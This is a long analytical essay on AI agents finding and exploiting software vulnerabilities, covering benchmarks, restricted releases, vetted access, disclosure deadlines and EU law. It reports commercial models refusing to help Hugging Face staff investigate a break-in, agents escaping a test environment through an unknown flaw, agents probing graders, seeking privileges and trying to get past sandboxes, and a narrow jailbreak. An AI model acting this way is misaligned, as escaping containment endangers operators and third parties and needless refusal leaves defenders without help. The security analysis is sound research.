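In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) wrote a 91-line agent that used GPT-4, a web browser, a terminal and a few other tools. They tested it on 15 disclosed vulnerabilities in copies of real software. The agent exploited 13 of the 15 (87%) when given the CVE description of each vulnerability and five attempts at each. A single attempt succeeded 40% of the time. GPT-3.5, eight open models and two standard security scanners exploited none.

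When Fang and colleagues removed the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15 vulnerabilities (7%), though it identified the right flaw in five cases. A toolmaker could fairly have described this agent as limited to known attacks, since it rarely succeeded without published details. The researchers still withheld its prompt for ethical reasons and offered it on request.

*Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from dividing the work among several agents. One agent explored a website and planned, and a manager agent passed the tasks to specialists in particular kinds of flaw. The team was tested on 14 known flaws without being given their descriptions, and exploited 42% of them within five attempts each. Single attempts succeeded 18% of the time, about four times the rate of a lone GPT-4 agent. In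 one run, an agent exploited a different flaw from the one in the CVE record, which has since become a common result.

Models then seemed to stall for a while. *ZeroDayBench* tested whether agents could find and patch 22 new critical flaws, and concluded that GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 couldn't yet do this on their own.

### Mythos Preview and restricted release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that could find new vulnerabilities itself. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a simple set-up in which they gave the model a program and its source code in an isolated container, with a prompt that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, tested its guesses by running the program, and wrote a report.

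Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. The previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of that experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

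Fang and colleagues could withhold their detailed prompt, but withholding a request that anyone could write is pointless. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to find or exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues attribute its ability to do so to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A toolmaker who wants to include only known attacks therefore can't keep this ability out by omitting security material from the package. If the tool lets users choose the model, an agent that could only repeat old attacks last year may find new ones today, without any change to its files.

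A tool that attacks only disclosed flaws has also become more dangerous. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave models recent security patches and asked for exploits of the flaws they repaired. Mythos Preview succeeded for 8 of 18 patches to Firefox's JavaScript engine, the first in just under an hour, and for 8 of 21 Windows patches, without the source code, at about $2,000 each. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8, a public model, produced two exploits for Firefox and none for Windows. These flaws were all n-days, so a ban on zero-days would not cover them.

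Anthropic responded by restricting access to the model. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from fuzzing tools, but think attackers could have the advantage at first if AI companies are careless about releases. Anthropic therefore started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access. According to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*, the Linux Foundation and 40 organisations that build or maintain critical software also took part.

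Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. As Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains, Fable 5 passes risky cybersecurity requests to a weaker model. Anthropic describes Mythos 5, which it released at the same time to a small group of defenders, as the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. The public could therefore use the underlying model, and the restriction now applied to what it would do for them.

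### Benchmarks built from old flaws

The toolmaker's problem is worse for people who measure these abilities, because they deliberately ask capable agents to attack systems. Most of them try to follow the rule by using flaws that vendors have already patched.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can build attacks on 41 patched flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. The agent gets the vulnerable code and the patch, and has 300 turns to build an attack with the engine's normal defences switched on. Automated tests check for 16 separate abilities, from reaching the faulty code to making the engine run the attacker's own program.

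All nine models usually reached the faulty code. Mythos Preview also managed to run its own program for 18 of the 41 flaws. Of the eight public models, only GPT-5.5 did this, for one flaw and only in OpenAI's own coding tool. The gap was large in May 2026, but stronger public models have come out since.

Lee and Brumley write that they confirmed "to the best of our ability" that the models produced no new zero-days. The grader helps with this at an early stage by running the same input on the vulnerable and repaired versions. A crash in only the vulnerable version suggests that the agent hit the intended flaw. Their qualification is still sensible, because the tests for later stages check what the attack achieved, and an agent could in principle achieve it through another flaw.

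*ExploitGym* shows how often agents do this. It has 898 tasks based on patched flaws in ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent gets one flaw, an input that triggers it, and normally two hours to obtain a secret that only a successful attack can reach. A second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the attack used the flaw supplied. When two researchers labelled 58 attempts themselves, the better of the two judging agents agreed with them on all 58.

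| Model | Secrets captured | Using the supplied flaw | Using another flaw | Supplied flaw, with standard defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |

In 206 of 575 captures, or about 36%, the agents used a flaw other than the one supplied. Usually an agent noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one. Less often, it decided that the supplied flaw was useless and searched the program for others.

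These figures don't show how many of the other flaws were zero-days. The programs are old versions, so their maintainers may have repaired many of the flaws since, and an agent may have recognised some from its training data. To find out, someone would have to test each attack on the current version of the program. The figures do show that a benchmark maker can take every task from public databases and still not control which flaws agents find.

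The agents in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face were also working on *ExploitGym*. They got out of their test environment through a previously unknown flaw in third-party software, according to *CatastropheBench* (Lunetta, Karger and Valentine, 2026), whose account relies on OpenAI's disclosure and press reports.

### A benchmark that should stay at zero

CatastropheBench takes the opposite approach and explicitly tasks agents with finding zero-days. The security company ZeroPath, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, published it in the same month. Valentine (2026) calls it a tripwire in *Introducing CatastropheBench*. Its main targets are then-current versions of seven programs that much of the internet depends on, including the web server nginx, the database PostgreSQL and Firefox. The agent gets the source code but no internet access and no hint about where to look, and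 there may be nothing to find.

To succeed, the agent has to make the target run a small program that leaves a record the agent can't forge. The grader then repeats the attack on fresh copies of the target, including a differently built one, without the model's help. Valentine wants the score to stay at zero and would treat any confirmed success as an incident:

1. The operators stop the other tests and store the records where few people can see them.
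2. They repeat the attack on clean systems and check that the test itself didn't fail.
3. They contact the vendor before anyone else.
4. They keep the exploit private, and can delay the public result until the vendor has had a chance to repair the flaw.

ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) reports the first results, in which neither GPT-5.6 nor Claude Opus 5 succeeded in any of its 19 runs. ZeroPath takes this as good news about the most capable models, but I think it shows fairly little. Opus 5 refused to take part in 10 of its runs, so more than half of its failures reflect its safeguards rather than its skill. The targets also include versions of the software from 2010 and 2015. There are 19 targets, so each model apparently had one try at each, while Carlini and colleagues needed a thousand runs to get their results on OpenBSD. ZeroPath didn't list a result for any Mythos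 model.

Lunetta and colleagues describe the old versions as controls that should prove the test can register a success, since people have had years to find the flaws in them. Both models scored zero on these too, which is a further reason for doubt. ZeroPath confirmed with two deliberately vulnerable programs that the grader works, so it is more likely that the agents had too few attempts or wouldn't try. A zero on current software may have the same cause.

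CatastropheBench satisfies all three readings of the known-attacks-only rule because it ships no attack on any of its main targets, even though its purpose is to get agents to find zero-days. Valentine concedes that people could misuse it, but argues that keeping it private wouldn't stop anyone from pointing a capable agent at the same public source code, while publishing it lets AI companies test a model before release. The argument is partly convincing, because the dangerous part is the model, which ZeroPath doesn't supply. But his reporting procedure is voluntary, so someone who downloads the benchmark and gets a non-zero score can keep the exploit without reporting it.

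### Rules about ability and use

If a package's contents no longer determine what it can do, a toolmaker or AI company needs additional rules. The main candidates are rules on who can use the tool to find new vulnerabilities, which systems they can use it on, who approves its actions, and what happens to its findings.

| Rule | What it controls | What an open-weight model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks only | The contents of the package | Nothing in the package, but the model can supply new attacks |
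| Vetted access | Who gets a strong model without its safeguards | Nobody can refuse a user or watch what they do |
| Limits on targets | Which systems the agent can reach | Users who run the tool themselves can remove the limits |
| Human approval | Which actions go ahead | The attacker is the person who approves |
| A commitment to report | What happens to new findings | Only users who want to report will do so |

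An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run on their own machines.

Vetted access is the most developed of these rules. OpenAI has a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has had three tiers since October 2026, gives approved users the company's strongest models with fewer safeguards.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | User limit |
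|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | None by default for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-ins, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | 25 |

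Applicants prove their identity and describe their work. For Red Team Access, organisations must also run background checks on staff, and in-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists reasons Anthropic may refuse an organisation, including the risk that a government could compel the organisation to hand over access.

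The programme also requires security firms to get separate approval before using their access for customers. A firm's staff may run the model themselves and deliver a report, or the firm may sell a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that customers can prompt. A company selling a penetration-testing agent that customers direct would therefore have to accept the ordinary safeguards or use another model.

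There is good evidence that safeguards stop people who ask openly. *ExploitGym*'s main results come from the vetted programmes, with the companies' filters off. When the researchers switched OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress on any exploit. The filters blocked 88% of attempts before the agent took any action, and the rest never got past initial exploration. But the researchers used ordinary prompts and didn't try to disguise the task.

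Disguised requests are harder to stop. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic said that its pre-release tests of Fable 5 had found no universal jailbreak. Amazon's researchers found a narrower jailbreak later that month.

None of this shows whether vetting keeps dishonest applicants out, which is a separate question from whether filters work. According to the headline of a story VKTR links to, an unauthorised group reportedly got into Anthropic's restricted model days after launch. A headline is weak evidence, but any vetting scheme is vulnerable to stolen or borrowed access.

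Vetting can also leave defenders without help. Lunetta and colleagues write that commercial models refused to help Hugging Face's staff investigate the July break-in because their questions resembled an attack, and the staff reportedly turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. A company can avoid this by getting approval before an emergency, but many small ones won't have thought of it.

Limits on targets work much better if software enforces them. Each *ExploitGym* agent was given a specific flaw to exploit, but the agents often used a different one. In *ExploitBench*, by contrast, the container restricted what agents could do. An audit of 615 runs found 21 serious cases in which agents looked for information about the grader, tried to gain extra privileges or tried to write outside their workspace. The restrictions stopped all of them. When ZeroPath read the transcripts, it also found attempts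 to get past its sandbox. But isolation fails if the software that provides it has a flaw the agent can find, as the July break-in showed.

Limiting an agent's targets can keep it from attacking third parties' systems, but it can't keep the agent from discovering zero-days. If a company points an agent at its own web server, the agent may well find an unknown flaw in nginx, and the same flaw exists in every other company's copy.

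I know of no good evidence on human approval as a defence against misuse, but it would be weak because a user who is the attacker will approve the attack. Approval can prevent accidents, but agents now take too many steps for anyone to check each one. Mythos Preview made an average of 289 calls to the model per *ExploitGym* task, or about 260,000 in total, and checking each for ten seconds would take around 720 hours. A person could more realistically approve the target at the start and the findings at the end.

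Anthropic does the second of these. Its staff sort the flaws that Mythos Preview finds, and professional reviewers check the most serious ones before a report goes to the maintainer. Reviewers gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviewed reports, which suggests that the reports are mostly sound and that maintainers receive few bad ones. But the review takes time, and when Carlini and colleagues wrote in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities found.

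This review is part of a commitment to report whatever the model finds. That commitment addresses the gap in the known-attacks-only rule most directly, because it sets out what happens to the zero-days the tool will produce. There is some evidence that it works at scale. ZeroPath cites a Mozilla report that a single AI model found 271 of the 423 security flaws fixed in Firefox 150. Anthropic has also made its promise partly checkable. For some unpatched flaws, it has published a cryptographic fingerprint of the document that describes them, and it will release the document after disclosure. Anyone can then check that the document matches the fingerprint, so Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding. It could still leave a finding out, because outsiders can't check for flaws that have no fingerprint.

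A company that runs the model can keep such a commitment, but a toolmaker whose users run the agent on their own computers usually doesn't learn what it found. The toolmaker could have the tool prepare a report for the affected vendor and ask the user to send it, much as FLARE-AI does for AI flaws. Dishonest users would ignore the request, but honest ones would probably find it helpful because they may not know whom to contact.

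### How much time restriction buys

All the rules on use work only if someone other than the user controls the model or the tool. In the spring of 2026, open-weight models were still well behind. GLM-5.1 exploited the supplied flaw in only 4 of *ExploitGym*'s 898 tasks, and neither it nor Kimi K2.6, another open-weight model, managed to run its own program in *ExploitBench*. GLM-5.1 also refused 23 of the *ExploitGym* tasks, but people who have a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing.

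Harder targets may make the gap look wider than it is for everyday software. The security company Forescout found that the open-weight Kimi K2.5 could find and exploit vulnerabilities without complex prompts, and named it and Claude Opus 4.6 the most capable models it tested. Its researchers also used AI to help discover four zero-days in OpenNDS, a program for managing guest access to networks, including one they had missed in an earlier manual analysis.

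Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models follow the leading closed ones within months. Restricted release is therefore best understood as a delay, and its value depends on how many flaws are repaired in the meantime. Standard defences also help, cutting Mythos Preview's successes in *ExploitGym* from 157 to 45 and GLM-5.1's from 4 to none. They work just as well whether or not a company has vetted the attacker.

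## How long should a new finding stay private when AI can find it too?

Once the embargo on a reported flaw ends, the flaw counts as known, and a toolmaker who follows the known-attacks-only rule may add it to a tool. For about a decade, the most influential limit on embargoes was Project Zero's 90 days. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced much shorter limits, largely because AI has made others more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo.

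### The odds of rediscovery

An embargo protects users only while no attacker knows about the flaw. If a criminal finds it on day 10 of a 90-day embargo, the remaining 80 days mostly keep users from learning that they are in danger.

In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. At a steady rate, the chance of rediscovery is about 1.4% during a 90-day embargo (1 − 0.943^(90/365)) and 0.5% during a 30-day one. That reduction is hardly worth giving the vendor two months less to fix the flaw. But if AI raised the chance to a hypothetical 20% a month, somebody else would find the flaw within 90 days 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% within 30 days. The argument for shorter deadlines therefore depends heavily on the real rate of rediscovery.

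RAND's estimate was probably too low for this purpose even in 2017, because it counted only flaws that the second finder disclosed, and an attacker wouldn't have disclosed one. In 2019 Google Project Zero wrote that attackers found the same bugs "regularly enough" for its policy to take this into account. So the 90 days were a compromise between a modest risk of rediscovery and the time vendors needed.

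Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for 2026, but several signs suggest it has risen. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug bounty gets 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The total number of reports has also grown, so the chance that any one report is a duplicate has risen by less. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public list of findings and noticed flaws that maintainers had apparently patched before Anthropic reported them. In one case, the company AISLE had found a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* mentions a paper in which public models such as GPT-5.5 rediscovered some of the flaws Mythos had found. The tests took place under controlled conditions, which may have made the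 search easier than it would be for an attacker starting from nothing.

### Eleven reports, and two weeks of Linux flaws

In the spring, security analyst Himanshu Anand made the best-known case against the 90-day limit. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* summarises the examples.

In April Anand told an online shop about a flaw that let anyone complete a purchase without paying. The shop replied that ten people had already reported it in the past six weeks. Anand asks how many others found it and said nothing. The flaw was still open when Anand wrote about it, though Anand describes no thefts. This case doesn't show how often several people find the same flaw, since Anand presumably chose it for being unusual. It is also a poor example for anyone arguing for earlier publication, because only the shop could fix its website. Publishing the details would have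 embarrassed the shop into acting, but it would also have shown everyone else how to take goods without paying.

Anand's second example concerns React, a toolkit for building websites. After React's developers released several security patches, Anand used a language model to turn one into a working exploit in 30 minutes. The exploit could only stop an application from running, and Anand tried it only on a private copy, so no users were harmed. The example suggests that the old habit of waiting a few days or weeks to install a patch has become dangerous, but it doesn't show how long the vendor should have to write one.

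Attackers used the two flaws in Linux. In late April a team called Xint Code published Copy Fail, a flaw that lets someone with an ordinary account take full control of nearly any Linux system released since 2017. A researcher had an idea about where to look, and an AI scan found the flaw in about an hour. According to Anand, Iranian attackers were using it within days to hijack servers and flood other sites with traffic.

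Dirty Frag followed about a week later, with much the same effect. Its finder, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed a five-day embargo with the companies and projects that distribute Linux so they could prepare updates together. Somebody else published details within hours, and Kim then released the full account. No distributor had an update ready, so administrators could only switch off the affected features or wait. Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

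The Decoder attributes the broken embargo to independent discovery. That may be right, but Kim had already submitted patches in public, so the other party could have started from those. Either way, the secret lasted only a few hours, so 30 and 90 days would both have been far too long, and the case is poor evidence for preferring one to the other. Copy Fail doesn't show which is better either, because the reported attacks came after publication. The Linux cases do support Anand's advice that vendors and administrators treat critical flaws as emergencies from the moment a report or a patch arrives.

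### The November deadlines

Project Zero announced its new policy, "Full X", on 13 November. X is the number of days between the report and publication. It starts at 90, falls to 60 on 2 February 2027 and reaches 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero publishes after X days whether or not the vendor has fixed the flaw, which partly revives the rule Willis announced in 2020.

Help Net Security reports Project Zero's three reasons. Language models help attackers find flaws, which makes rediscovery during an embargo more likely. They also shorten the time from patch to exploit so much that the team now assumes it is zero, which removes the reason for waiting a month after the patch. And the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it used to find a few a year, so it no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed.

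The assumption of zero time is deliberately pessimistic, and Project Zero calls it imperfect. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, even Mythos Preview turned fewer than half of the Firefox patches into exploits. Published details still save a less capable attacker some work, and users will have less time to install a patch before that attacker has the details. If a vendor patches on day 25 under a 30-day rule, its customers have five days to install the update before the details come out, compared with 30 under the old policy.

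Anthropic followed on 16 November. For flaws it reports from 1 January 2027, it aims to publish critical and high-severity ones after 30 days and the rest after 45. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, the company's reason is that the old policies assumed flaws would be fixed at human speed and others would rarely find the same flaws, and "Neither assumption holds today." Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, but doesn't give a rate.

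The table compares both policies with OpenAI's, which has no deadline. The details come from Help Net Security's reports, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, and OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

| | Project Zero | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time before publication | 90 days, then 60, then 30 | 30 days for serious flaws, 45 for others | Open-ended |
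| The vendor patches early | No change to the date | Full details normally follow 30 days after the patch | Usually publishes only with the vendor's consent |
| The vendor needs longer | Rare exceptions for hardware | 14 more days if a fix is under way, longer for exceptionally complex repairs | No deadline to extend |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | A separate Google policy, with 7 days | 7 days, and 7 more on request | May publish |
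| The vendor doesn't answer | Publishes on the date | Tries an outside coordinator after 15 days, then publishes on the date | May publish |

Project Zero and Anthropic disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its disclosure deadline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Project Zero argues that severity affects how much a flaw can harm users but not how likely attackers are to find it. This is a good argument for a single flaw. Greater severity makes it worse to leave users uninformed, but also worse to publish before there is a fix, so severity alone doesn't favour an earlier date. However, a maintainer with 40 reports has to decide which to handle first, and two deadlines based on severity give some guidance. Project Zero needs them less because it reports only flaws it considers serious.

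OpenAI started from much the same forecast as the other two but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complicated ones, and reasons that maintainers will need more time and help to fix them, so it sets no fixed date for publication. It can still publish without consent if, for example, a vendor doesn't act with "appropriate diligence". This is easier on a small project that is doing its best, but a vendor can't know in advance when OpenAI will decide to publish, so it has less reason to hurry than it would with a fixed date.

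A published deadline also helps only if it is enforced. Anthropic has been holding back some serious findings past its own 90-day limit. It is now giving the maintainers another 30 days and then plans to publish. The new policy doesn't cover findings that no person has reviewed, including those from Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects, and Anthropic hasn't said what deadline applies to them.

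### The PHP leak

A flaw in PHP, the programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, is a good test of the new deadlines because several groups found it and fixing it took more than two months. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* describes the case, based on the PHP project's own account.

In 2024 a PHP developer noticed signs that PHP could corrupt its own memory after running out of it. Nobody had shown that an attacker could use this. Every proposed fix had drawbacks, such as breaking older programs, and the maintainers couldn't agree on one. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security company Calif reported that the fault let an outsider run code on a server. OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. On 24 August Wiz, another security company, reported a second way to reach the fault. The maintainers made the fix their top priority from 11 August and released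 it on 21 October, along with a fix for a second critical flaw.

The patch took 71 days. The old 90-day limit would have left 19 days to spare. A strict 60-day limit would have made the details public 11 days before the patch, and a strict 30-day limit 41 days before. Anthropic's policy might have allowed more time for a fix this difficult, but Project Zero's probably wouldn't. A shorter deadline might have hurried the maintainers a little, though the problem was already their top priority.

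The flaws stayed secret for ten weeks, then leaked within a day. On 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the CVE identifiers with an exaggerated severity score. In Tom's Hardware's *Consultant comes clean for sparking worldwide panic*, the user apologises and explains that a contact had said there was no embargo. The post contained no technical details, but the PHP project brought its release forward by a day. Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit working and deleted it after others had copied it. iTnews' *Critical flaws strike PHP as disclosure embargo is broken* (2026) reports that a researcher also posted what were supposedly full details and two sample exploits, though iTnews couldn't confirm that the exploits worked.

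The next morning Chainguard, a company that supplies ready-built software, released the fix more than six hours early. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of PHP's development, objected that attackers could study the fix before most users could install it, according to Mynavi News' *PHPの重大脆弱性、情報流出と修正版の先行公開で混乱* (2026). Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, answered that the company had consulted several researchers first, told the rest of the group immediately and given the fix to everyone, not only its customers.

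The main effect on users was disruption. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reports that Britain's NCSC advised anyone who couldn't patch to go offline. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services took sites down, and parts of Wikipedia went offline. Australia's cyber security agency also took down its site, which carried its advice about the flaws. Attack attempts began within hours of the release, and three weeks later there had been millions, but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mostly through firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. The flaws proved hard to exploit on a live system, and some experts now think the warnings were exaggerated.

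Supporters of short deadlines can point to the two companies that reported the same fault on the same day, since an attacker might have found it too. But none of these accounts mentions an attack before the leak, and the embargo gave the maintainers time for a repair that 30 days would not have covered. The embargo failed because of a rumour, a careless upload and a company that didn't wait. CERT/CC's old warning that secrets leak as more people share them explains this failure better than AI does.

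### Can maintainers keep up?

Shorter deadlines help only if vendors can meet them. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, fears that "eventually, the software maintainers are just going to burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had fixed all but one of the bugs the team reported to them in 2026 within 30 days, and that the other took 31.

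Anthropic's figures look very different. Anthropic (2026) says it had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of patches for 629, about 12%. Part of the gap is due to timing, since Anthropic added most of the entries on its public list after September. Another part is due to the quality of the reports. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them directly to maintainers without a check by an outside security firm, and warns that these may include false alarms. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) gives the example of curl, a data transfer program built into many products. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports, examined 34 and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

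Silvanovich is probably right that volunteers can fix a well-documented bug in a month, but Hutchins may still be right about what happens when hundreds of reports arrive from many finders. Shivam, in *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000+ vulnerabilities, flags security bottleneck*, reported in May that serious bugs took about two weeks on average to patch, but maintainers had patched only 97 of Anthropic's findings by then, and the quickest repairs are finished first. For commercial vendors, Lbath and colleagues found that the typical time from report to fix was around 100 days and had not changed recently. Those figures come from a programme with a 120-day limit, however, so vendors may be using the time they have.

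Vendors told Project Zero that its deadlines might force them to fix its bugs before more serious ones that had no deadline, and that some companies might stop trying if they saw no chance of meeting the date. They also feared that a sudden change would expose unfixed bugs to attackers, so Project Zero phased in the deadlines. That doesn't address the first complaint, though. If every finder sets a 30-day limit, the limits no longer help a maintainer decide what to fix first.

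Small projects have the least capacity to fix flaws quickly. The PHP Foundation has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. While working on the two critical flaws, the maintainers also had to deal with more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce.

Anthropic includes a proposed patch in its reports where it can, and tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large batch of them. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that in June about 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, launched Akrites, a shared team that handles vulnerability reports for important open-source projects. If such a team can sort and repair flaws for many projects at once, it would help volunteer maintainers more than an extra month of secrecy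 would.

### Should bugs found with AI have an embargo at all?

Some maintainers would go further than Project Zero. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Stanley, 2026), a post to the open-source security mailing list oss-security, describes a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models. Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for large projects, was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat a discovery made with a language model, and to stop handling such bugs in secret. Stanley also worried that because AI services may train on what their users type, a researcher who discusses a secret flaw with a chatbot might help the next user find it.

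Dahlman (2026) replied that training a new model takes much longer than the 14 days for which the list keeps reports private, so this kind of leak shouldn't be the main concern. Dahlman also objected to treating all AI discoveries alike. Anyone can find a flaw that a small model finds on a desktop computer, but one that cost Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars to find may stay hidden for some time. Dropping the embargo also turns each report into an emergency, which interrupts maintainers and slows their other repairs without producing a fix any sooner.

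Dahlman's distinction is right in principle, but maintainers can rarely apply it. The report may not include the cost of the search, and that cost falls with each new model. Stanley's proposal makes the most sense for bugs that are cheap to find, since attackers can find them too. Handling those bugs in public would at least let other finders see that somebody had already reported them. Three weeks later, Coopersmith (2026) linked to Linux kernel maintainers and developers of DNS servers (the software that looks up internet addresses) who seemed to share Stanley's view. Lucas Holt, another participant, asked anyone who goes public at once to have their AI write a possible patch too, as a small courtesy.

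### What toolmakers can include

For toolmakers, the main effect of shorter disclosure deadlines is that more attacks will become public before the flaw is fixed. If a vendor needs 100 days to repair a flaw, a 90-day deadline leaves it public and unpatched for 10 days, and a 30-day deadline for 70. Faster repairs will shorten that period, but a toolmaker that promises to include "only publicly documented attacks" could include the attack throughout it. The same promise would therefore allow considerably more attacks on unpatched flaws than it does now.

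The strictest reading of the known-attacks-only rule offers some protection because it also requires somebody else to have published a working exploit, but that may happen soon after the details are out. A toolmaker could instead wait until a fix has been available for a set period, perhaps 30 days. Customers then couldn't use the tool to test for a flaw during the weeks when attackers are most interested in it.

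One compromise is to release a check for a flaw as soon as the flaw is public, and add the exploit only after users have had time to install the fix. SATAN worked roughly this way, reporting weaknesses without exploiting them. But harmless checks can be wrong. After the PHP release, a Rapid7 executive told ITPro that version numbers were unreliable and that external scans gave both false positives and false negatives. A customer may need a test closer to the real attack to confirm that a fix worked, and a toolmaker could give that test to verified owners first.

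Waiting for a fix also needs its own time limit. When the PHP patches came out, 73% of installations ran versions that the project no longer supported, and it offered only minimal source code fixes for them. A toolmaker who waited for all of these to get a normal update would never add the test, and the owners of those systems are among the people who most need to know they are exposed.

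## What do laws, conferences and code hosts require?

A toolmaker that waits for a fix before adding an exploit is usually following its own policy rather than a law. Most of the relevant laws cover matters such as when a vendor must report an attack, what a tool is for, and who may buy it abroad. China comes closest to requiring part of the known-attacks-only rule. GitHub and the main security conferences have their own rules, but only the conferences expect researchers to tell the vendor first.

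| Source of the rule | May a toolmaker publish a known exploit? | May it publish an undisclosed one? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Yes, the reporting duty doesn't restrict it | Yes, but the vendor must report any attacks that follow |
| China's 2021 rules | Probably, if the tool isn't made for harmful use | Not before a fix, with a narrow exception |
| German criminal code | Yes, unless the tool has a criminal purpose | The same |
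| UK Computer Misuse Act | Yes, unless the maker intends or expects criminal use | The same, but expected misuse is harder to deny |
| Export controls | Yes, if everyone can get it | The same, though private sales abroad may need a licence |
| US copyright law | Usually | Usually |
| GitHub | Yes, unless it directly supports attacks | The same |
| Main security conferences | Yes, with a discussion of ethics | At most of them, only after telling the vendor |

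### Europe's reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are using, as well as severe security incidents. Markovic (2026), in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had its reporting platform running on time.

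The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives three deadlines for an exploited vulnerability:

1. The manufacturer sends an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation.
2. It sends a full notification within 72 hours of learning about it.
3. It sends a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available.

The report goes to a national incident response team and normally to ENISA at the same time. The team then shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. Late or missing reports can cost a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *24-hour Reporting Deadline Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act Now In Effect*.

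This duty falls only on the maker of the vulnerable product, and only once somebody has exploited the flaw. The preamble to the Act, as published on EUR-Lex, says a vulnerability is actively exploited when the manufacturer establishes that a malicious actor used it to cause a breach. It adds that flaws found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory reporting. So the Act doesn't require a toolmaker who finds a zero-day in someone else's software to report it, and the reporting duty doesn't prevent anyone from publishing an exploit. Anyone may report a flaw voluntarily, though Markovic writes that the platform will only accept voluntary reports later.

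Publication can still lead to a reporting deadline for the vendor. If criminals use an exploit from an archive like Exploitarium against a vendor's customers, the vendor has to warn the authorities within a day of finding out, while also trying to write a patch.

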